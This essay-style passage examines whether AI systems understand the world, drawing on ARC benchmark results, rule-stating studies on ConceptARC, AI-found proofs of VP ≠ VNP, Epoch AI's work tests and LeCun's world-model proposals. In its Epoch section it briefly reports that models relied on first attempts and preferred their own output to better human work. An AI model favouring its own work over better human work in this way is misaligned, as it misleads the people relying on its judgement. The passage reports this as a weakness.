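The second example comes from mathematics, where checking a proof is different from understanding it. In 1990 Don Zagier proved in one sentence that every prime number that is one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. He considered all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p, where p is the prime. An ingenious rule pairs them off with exactly one left over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them off, so it must leave at least one triple unpaired. In that triple y equals z, so p = x² + (2y)².

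For p = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping the last two numbers in each triple pairs the first two triples and leaves the third unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Many mathematicians can check each step of the general proof without seeing why anyone would think of it. Someone who understands the proof can pick out the key step, explain why the triples are a natural choice and summarise the strategy.

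These are real parts of understanding, and following a list of valid steps doesn't provide them. But treating each line of a proof as a state is a strange way to apply the idea of a world model. A model of the triples and their pairings would explain more, because it would show why something has to be left over, though it still wouldn't explain how Zagier came to choose them. All three signs of understanding are also abilities an examiner could test, so this example favours an ability-based account more than it counts against machines.

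The last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper in saying that a person who can picture the jumps doesn't understand the theory unless they also know what problem it solved. The problem was to explain why heated elements give off light only at certain frequencies, and Bohr did this by matching each frequency to the energy an electron loses in a jump.

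This is the least convincing of the three. A model that included the light as well as the electrons would contain the link between them, and adding the light would not be artificial. The model would still leave out why physicists in 1913 needed a new theory. That matters for understanding Bohr's achievement, but a person can understand atoms very well without knowing any history.

Defenders of the common-sense objection can point to the same gap, although their argument does not depend on proofs or atoms. Its third premise requires a grasp of what cyclists will do next and why. A model that tracks a cyclist's position and speed can predict that she will swerve round a parked van. To represent why she swerves, it also needs internal states that represent what she can see and where she wants to go, and researchers would have to look for those separately.

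## The ARC puzzles: testing whether a system can abstract

Othello-GPT learned its game from 20 million game records, whereas a person can pick up the rules in a few minutes. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought differences like this in learning mattered more than how well the learner ends up performing. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles to measure them, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Solving the puzzles takes almost no knowledge of the everyday world, but it does take abstraction, which means treating different situations alike because they share the features that matter. The main reply to the common-sense objection is that a system can pick out what matters without a store of facts, so ARC is a good test of that reply.

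### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI by comparing its skill with people's at particular tasks, such as board games. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so developers can reach any level of skill at a task if they can build in unlimited knowledge of it or train on unlimited data. Nobody can then infer from the system's skill how it would handle a task that is new to it.

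He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula relies on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, it comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the experience it gains while learning the task. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after 100,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as describing intelligence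 as a process and skill as its output.

That paper accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The same doubt applies to common sense, which requires knowledge as well as the ability to apply it. Chollet's definition covers at most the ability to apply knowledge, so a fast learner who had never heard of a car wash could still rate very highly by that definition.

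### A puzzle and a shortcut

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it exactly to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and published 800, keeping the rest private so that nobody could train a system on them.

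To compare people and machines fairly, he assumed only the kind of knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after:

- **Objects.** Neighbouring cells of one colour may form a single thing, which can move or lie partly behind another.
- **Number.** The solver can count shapes and compare small quantities.
- **Simple geometry.** This includes lines, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside.
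- **Goals.** A line may head for a target, for example, and go round whatever is in its way.

The solver also has to assume that a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one. No puzzle requires language or facts about cars or weather.

Melanie Mitchell's group studied ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the same format, which she had helped to create. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which each starting grid contains several coloured shapes. In the transformed grid, the highest and lowest shapes are missing and the others are unchanged. One person gave the rule as "remove the top object and the bottom object only", which is what the designers intended.

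Language models usually receive these grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came up with a different rule. It sorted the shapes by number of cells, broke ties by the colour's digit, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration, because the highest and lowest shapes there happened to come first in that order, but Gemini's answer to the test grid was wrong.

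The demonstrations don't prove Gemini's rule wrong, since any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The designers rely on people's preference for simple rules about objects, which may seem like just a human habit. A better reason to prefer the intended rule is that it still works if someone recolours the grid or draws the top shape larger, while Gemini's rule can fail after either change.

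### The first two versions

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was still far behind people on ConceptARC. The 2024 ARC competition offered a grand prize of $600,000 for any program that solved more than 85% of 100 private puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. Chollet and colleagues then tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in steps before answering, on a different set of 100 unpublished puzzles. In December 2024, it scored 76% at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough".

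ARC Prize, the nonprofit organisation that now runs the tests, announced a harder second version in March 2025. The format stayed the same, but o3 scored only 3% on it, as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out. These are the main results for both versions:

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First | Best competition entry | 54% |
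| December 2024 | First | o3, early version | 88% |
| May 2025 | Second | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Second | Best competition entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | Second | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Second | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | Second | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025). The 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's list of results, where the strongest models also reach 98.5% on the first version.

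People often call the puzzles easy for humans, which is truer of a group than of an individual. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. But on the easier public set, people averaged 64%. Each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public, but the average person got 66%, according to an interview in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. So the best models of 2026 do much better on the second version than most people.

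A score alone doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it leaves out what the system needed to reach that score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. Cost is useful to know, but it isn't the experience in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize designed the third version of its benchmark to measure part of that experience directly.

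### Games without instructions

The third version, launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small games instead of single puzzles. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it the rules, which cells belong to an object, or what counts as winning. It has to try actions, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

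ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games, then calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who finished it. A system loses marks if it needs more actions than the median, and scores 100% if it finishes every level without exceeding it. Because the median leaves out everyone who gave up, the standard is somewhat higher than a typical person's performance.

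The best score at launch was 0.51%. The table shows how it rose over the next eight months, with one column for each of the two ways ARC Prize connects a model to the games:

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
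| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the 79%. ARC Prize lists the 97.7% without naming the set-up. That figure is so much higher that it presumably comes from an adapted set-up.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, using the adapted set-up, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

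The model's notes help explain how. While playing, it wrote down where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next, in a shorthand it had made up for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another lists, in order, how far to extend or shorten each part of a mechanism. These notes describe a state and the actions that change it, so they amount to a world model that anyone can read without a probe.

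### What an adapted set-up adds

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each grid, passes its action back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees on the next turn. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

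OpenAI had pressed for this change. In July 2026 it published *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, about the effect of those two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it used one standardised approach to keep comparisons fair. Since September it has reported both kinds of score.

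In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping its earlier work evidently helped the model far more than thinking harder about each move did.

The adapted score is the fairer measure of whether the model can abstract. The harness contains no information about the games and no advice on how to play them, so The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is misleading. People who played the games also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Many would probably have done worse if ARC Prize had wiped that memory after each move and left them only their notes. ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for keeping the standard score, since deciding what to write down is itself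 an ability and a shared harness lets it compare models from different companies. The choice of score changes the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up and trails it in the adapted one.

Some other harnesses do add advice. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which requires the model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in the official set-up. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

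Schema's designers supplied a method for finding things out, which in Chollet's terms is part of the prior knowledge. The models still had to discover the rules of each game, so the results show that they could abstract well when made to work systematically. But both the model and the method contributed to the success, as they did when the four-step prompt helped Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash question.

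### Right answers from unintended rules

Gemini's rule about sizes and colour codes led to a wrong answer, so the error would show up in a test score. Other shortcuts produce the right answer. In a second puzzle from ConceptARC, the input is a strip of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly with a rule that found the least frequent colours and returned the one with the second-smallest code. On a strip coded 2, 4, 7, for example, this rule gives 4, which is in the middle. On 4, 2, 7 it also gives 4, but the middle colour is 2.

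To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 test grids in ConceptARC, which cover 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each model had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended ones, unintended ones that still fitted the demonstrations, and ones that didn't fit. When four of them classified the same rules independently, pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

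The models attempted the puzzles once as digits and once as images. In the results below, they could also write and run short Python programs.

| | Right answers, digits | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

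People, who saw only images, got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did with digits. But only about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule.

That comparison is uncertain. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's right answers, because those rules were missing or unclear. If all of them had been bad rules, which is improbable, people would have been about as likely as o3 to get the right answer for the wrong reason. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours.

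In the study, when o3 worked from digits, it got the test grid right about 96% of the time if it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time if it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. The unintended rules therefore carried over poorly even to a test grid that the designers had made for the same puzzle. This counts against another defense of the models, that an unintended rule is just a different way of solving the puzzle.

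Some of the rules came close to the right idea. In one group of puzzles, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because a shape that lies under others has parts missing, but the rule would wrongly pick a thin shape on top of a solid one. A person could see that one shape was partly hidden behind another without measuring anything. A driver uses a similar ability when a cyclist passes behind a parked car.

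A model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing the stated rules with the grids, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases. A match is fair evidence that the model used the rule, but the model could still have made up the explanation afterwards.

### Digits and images

Scores for correct grids fell sharply when the models worked from images, but their grasp of the concepts fell less. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, Gemini about four times as often. Many of the errors came from misreading the picture, such as getting the number of rows wrong or misplacing a shape by one cell. Scoring only the grids therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when they worked from digits and understated it when they worked from images.

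These models are from 2025, so the figures probably don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. Beger and colleagues also tested one newer model, GPT-5.2, in a small experiment. They replaced the ten digits with ten symbols such as "!" and "&", which doesn't change the logic of the puzzles. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second.

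The researchers concluded that training on ARC puzzles had made GPT-5.2 too reliant on the digits. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model may also read rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of digits, regardless of its training. Either way, the drop counts against treating the usual score as a measure of abstraction, since someone who had grasped the rule could apply it whatever symbol stood for red. The model still solved most of the first version's puzzles in the unfamiliar code, so it can't have depended entirely on the digits.

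*PotARCin* (2026) proposes to keep using the first version of ARC to test whether a system that has worked out a rule can apply it again in closely related cases. A single correct grid isn't enough to establish this.

### What high scores support

The scores are good evidence for the reply to the common-sense objection. Nobody gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of the hidden games, and it could not have learned them from text. It worked them out from its own moves, usually in fewer steps than people needed. The third version is also harder to pass with shortcuts than the first. A rule that happens to fit two or three demonstrations may produce one correct grid, but in a game it soon leads to a wrong prediction, and the player then has to replace it or waste moves. So the study of stated rules gives more reason to distrust scores on the first version than on the third.

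Critics who think explicit knowledge matters can also claim some of the credit. GPT-6 Astra wrote statements about the game and reasoned from them, rather than playing by the kind of wordless skill Browning describes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point about the form of the knowledge. But a trained network produced these statements as needed, without engineers entering them as Cyc's staff had to. Defenders of learning had said this was possible.

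Chollet's original argument gives another reason for caution. The count of actions measures only the experience a model gains within one game, not its earlier training. For a large language model, that training includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and may include many similar puzzles. The models may therefore have reached 100% partly through this training. The jump from under 1% to 100% in eight months could reflect that, a real improvement in general ability, or both. But even if developers trained for games of this type, the models learned something general enough to cover games they had never seen. Similarly, a person who practises many logic puzzles gets better at new ones without having memorised the answers.

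The harder question is how far the ability extends beyond games of this type. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. ARC Prize's own statements differ in emphasis. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) described novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". After GPT-6 Astra's success, ARC Prize stressed that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it was not simply changing its standard after the success.

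Both statements can be true, because everyday problems make those demands and others. In a grid puzzle, everything the solver needs is on the screen or can be found by pressing a button, whereas the deciding fact in the car wash question was not stated. A game also responds to the same action in the same way every time, and a player who guesses wrong loses a few moves. The Waymo car that drove into the flood in San Antonio could not test the water and then start over.

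The games are also so unrelated that understanding one perfectly teaches a player almost nothing about the next. The tests therefore can't show whether a system's knowledge is connected in the way critics think understanding requires. An ARC player never has to combine different kinds of knowledge, as a driver must when a school bus stops.

Marcus expects the newest models to do best where a computer can check the answer, as in these games and much of mathematics, and to run into many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This prediction is useful because it can be tested. If models that excel at the games also handle unfamiliar everyday tasks well, it will be hard to argue that their abstraction works only in small artificial worlds.

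## Language models in late 2026: whether "narrow" still fits

Evidence for both halves of Marcus's prediction appeared in November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that six recent language models all fell short on the open-ended work its staff do. Less than a week later, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 47 years.

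The common-sense objection was developed in response to systems with a single job, such as labelling images. A language model is also narrow under a strict reading of the definition, because its input is always text or images and its output is nearly always text. But people can express almost any non-physical task in text. They ask the same model to write software, forecast an election or prove a theorem, so the fixed format hardly limits what the model can do.

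Some successes come from systems built for the purpose, as a critic might suspect, but Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that a single general model produced the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. The company tried it on about 4,000 open problems, and it solved roughly a tenth of them, with about three hours of heavy computing for each solution. The model is unreliable on hard problems, but "narrow" describes it poorly because its solutions span nearly every branch of mathematics.

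### What the new theorem says

The November theorem, VP ≠ VNP, compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. To get the permanent, choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them together. Do this in every possible way and add up the products:

perm(A) = Σ A(1, σ(1)) · A(2, σ(2)) · … · A(n, σ(n))

Here A(i, j) is the number in row i and column j, and the sum covers every way σ of giving each of the n rows a different column. The determinant is the same sum except that half the products are subtracted. The matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has determinant 0 and permanent 450 (Gil 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

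A matrix with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can repeat this step to simplify the matrix and find the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. The same step can change the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast method for calculating it.

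"Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. VP is the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate this fast using only addition and multiplication. VNP includes all of VP and also the permanent. A fast method for the permanent would provide one for everything else in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no such method exists.

According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where c is a positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, this is the same as

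n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

The exponent grows very slowly as the matrix gets larger, but it eventually passes any fixed number. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its result is slightly weaker. The fastest known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the permanent may be much harder to compute than either proof shows.

The theorem is related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle that conjecture, because ordinary programs can do more with the digits of a number than add and multiply. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

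In Fortnow's outline on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof has two cases. One depends on the rank of a matrix, which measures how much independent information its rows contain. The other uses diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique that builds something different from every item on a list by making it differ from the first item in one place, the second in another, and so on. The proof uses almost none of the elaborate geometric programme that mathematicians had developed to attack the problem.

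### How Lean checked the proof

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects any proof with a gap, including gaps that a human referee may miss because the wording is confident. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally apply.

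A reader still has to check that the formal statement is the theorem they care about, since Lean will also accept a correct proof of a different statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it. The post also mentions that OpenAI's October release included three papers, none with Lean code, that had a sign error and have since been retracted.

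### Does a new proof require understanding?

On an ability-based account, a new proof is substantial evidence of understanding. The model can't have memorised an argument nobody had written, and Lean would reject text that only resembled a proof. But proving a theorem is only one of the abilities we expect from someone who understands it. Gupta and Pruthi's example of the one-sentence proof about primes suggested others, such as picking out the key step and summarising the strategy.

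An AI proof can be badly explained even when a model can give a reasonable account of part of it. One of OpenAI's October proofs concerned the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and said it cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. Yet when she asked GPT-6 Astra what one central construction was supposed to achieve, it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper.

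The paper failed as an explanation, but a model could supply part of the explanation when asked, which suggests some grasp of the strategy. A mathematician who understood the proof as well as Moshkovitz now does would probably have put the main idea in the introduction, though many human mathematicians also write badly.

On a model-based account, it matters what guided the search. Lean can reject a bad step, but it doesn't identify which intermediate results to aim for. Blind trial and error would be hopeless for a proof of this length, so something inside the model must represent which lines of argument are promising. Identifying it would take the kind of work researchers did on Othello-GPT.

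*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's activity first represented Texas and then Austin, so it took two steps, as a person would. This makes it more plausible that larger models also reason through intermediate ideas, but the example is much simpler than 70 pages of reasoning about permanents.

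Mathematics also mostly sidesteps Bender and Koller's objection. Their octopus had never connected the word "stick" with a physical stick. But permanents aren't physical objects, and people learn about them from definitions and examples on a page, much as a language model does. A critic can therefore accept that a model understands the theorem and still deny that it understands sticks. The proofs refute the claim that AI is narrow, but they hardly test its everyday common sense.

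### Epoch AI's staff standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tests that are closer to everyday judgement. Epoch AI based them on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use ordinary tools, and Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%.

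*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

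On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Most adults would also fail to meet Epoch's standard, so a model's failure to match a specialist isn't evidence that it lacks common sense. The kinds of failure are more informative. One is failing to pick out the finding that matters from a long list of true ones, which is close to Bar-Hillel's problem of finding the relevant facts. A theorem prover has an easier version of this problem, since its goal is fixed and Lean checks each attempt. A model writing a research report has no similar check to show that its first draft has buried the main point.

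This is roughly what Marcus predicted. But an average of 82% would be surprising from a system with no grasp of what matters. Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, so if Epoch used the same tasks and marking in both, a verdict based on the October models would have been out of date within weeks.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes the same unevenness more favourably in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition. The model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder for critics to use, because whether the model buried the main finding is more a matter of judgement than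 whether it was wrong to tell someone to walk to the car wash.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun's case against language models doesn't depend on such mistakes. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta before leaving to start the company AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a July 2026 talk in which he granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but denied that they will lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online.

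On this view, text suits language models because it comes in separate pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The physical world is continuous, so a falling cup passes through infinitely many positions, and a slight change of grip can decide whether it falls at all. LeCun often asks why we have machines that pass exams but no household robot that can clear a table as well as a child. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas self-driving car companies have needed enormous amounts of driving data.

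The teenager is a better example than the robot. She learns to drive quickly because she has spent 16 years learning how things move and what people do, so lessons only need to add the controls and the rules. In Chollet's terms, she brings a great deal of prior knowledge. LeCun argues that she acquired it without anyone labelling the world for her, and that a machine should be able to do the same. Waymo's crash record shows that a machine can become a safe driver by a much more laborious route, but not that it could then learn to ride a bicycle.

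A robot's failures are harder to interpret than a chatbot's because they may come from its body, such as a poor gripper or too few touch sensors, rather than from a lack of understanding. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert observes that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the cup and the movement of a hand. But a person with paralysed hands can't pick one up either, and still understands mugs. To test a robot's understanding separately from its body, researchers have to test what it predicts will happen.

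### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an AI system "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News. One way to build one is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, but most of a picture is unpredictable and unimportant. For a video of a car turning at a junction, the network would have to predict the movement of every leaf on the trees behind the car.

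LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its training works like this:

1. Researchers hide part of a video from the network.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called features.
3. A predictor uses those features to guess the features of the hidden part.
4. A second encoder, which is a slowly updated copy of the first, calculates the features of what was really there.
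5. The training procedure adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

If x is the visible part and y the hidden part, the network learns to reduce

error = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

where E is the encoder, E′ its slower copy and P the predictor. The network never has to redraw the leaves. It can leave them out of the features altogether and keep the position of the car, which is abstraction in the sense that matters for the reply to the common-sense objection. It could also cheat by giving every video the same features, since its predictions would then always be right. The slow copy is there to prevent this.

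A group that included LeCun tested the idea in 2025 with a method psychologists use on babies. The researchers showed a network called V-JEPA pairs of short videos, one possible and one impossible, such as one in which an object rolls behind a screen and fails to reappear. They counted the network as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. On a set of pairs called IntPhys, V-JEPA was right about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that predicted pixels did only slightly better than guessing, and so did language models that could process video.

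This is good evidence that predicting features can teach a network that hidden objects still exist. It is weaker evidence against language models in general, because the comparison used models from 2024. V-JEPA also succeeded only on simple scenes. Later in 2025 Meta released a harder set of videos, IntPhys 2, on which people were nearly perfect and most models scored about 50%.

V-JEPA 2, the next version, also controlled a robot arm. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only about 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, it predicted the features that would result from various movements and chose the movement whose predicted features were closest to those of a picture of the goal. In rooms it had never seen, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65 to 80% of the time. This is still far from being able to clear a table, but 62 hours is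 much closer to the time a teenager spends practicing driving than to the hours of driving a robotaxi company records.

These results support LeCun's claim that video teaches some things efficiently. They don't show that a language model can't learn those things by other means, or that a world model of this kind would have the connected understanding critics ask for. For example, a car that keeps track of a hidden bus may still not understand why the bus has stopped. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who runs a rival company, says world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", so a critic who dismisses language models because they only learn statistics would have to dismiss world models too.

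### Strange intelligence

LeCun and most other critics take human abilities as the standard. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that this standard misleads us about machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Since there are countless goals and no neutral way to weigh them, they think no single scale can rank a person, a dolphin and a language model.

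They argue that many critics of AI implicitly assume such a scale. If there were one, a mistake no human would make, like taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would be enough to put a system far below us. Without one, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot. Optical illusions reveal blind spots in people too, but nobody takes them as proof that we lack general intelligence.

Their best evidence comes from images that a network mislabels after changes too slight for people to see. Critics often take these errors as a sign that the network never grasped the category. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks respond consistently to real features of such images that people can't detect. On this reading, the errors are a sign that networks use a different method from people, which should be expected to fail in different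 places.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about success. An IQ test may indicate wider abilities in people, but a high score doesn't justify the same conclusion about a machine. The proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't justify it either, as Epoch's results confirm. They also reject the sharp line between narrow and general intelligence. A language model can pursue a very wide range of goals at a keyboard but very few in a kitchen, and people would achieve almost nothing in interstellar space.

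This is a good reply to anyone who infers a general lack of understanding from one odd answer. It doesn't answer Davis and Marcus, who rely on failures that keep turning up, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that failure on a small range of tasks proves little.

The comparison with optical illusions is also too generous to current models. When two equal lines look unequal, a person can measure them and act on the result, even though the illusion remains. A blind spot matters much less if you can find it and work round it. Epoch's models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work, which suggests that they are still poor at finding and working round their blind spots outside mathematics, where Lean does the checking.

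### Two misconceptions

Keller and Eisenmann defend language models on different grounds. They think many denials of machine understanding rest on two mistakes. The first is to assume that a simple training goal, such as predicting the next word, must produce simple processing. What a system learns in order to reach a goal can be far more complicated than the goal itself. Evolution, for example, optimized for survival and reproduction, and it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships.

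They are right, and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is a clear example. But the argument shows only that training on text could produce understanding. LeCun can accept that and still say that text leaves out most of what a child sees.

The second mistake is to treat understanding as all or nothing, and so to take any task that people pass and models fail as proof that models lack the ability. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test of whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. In the original story, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if she still believed the label. Ullman concluded that such models probably can't represent beliefs at all.

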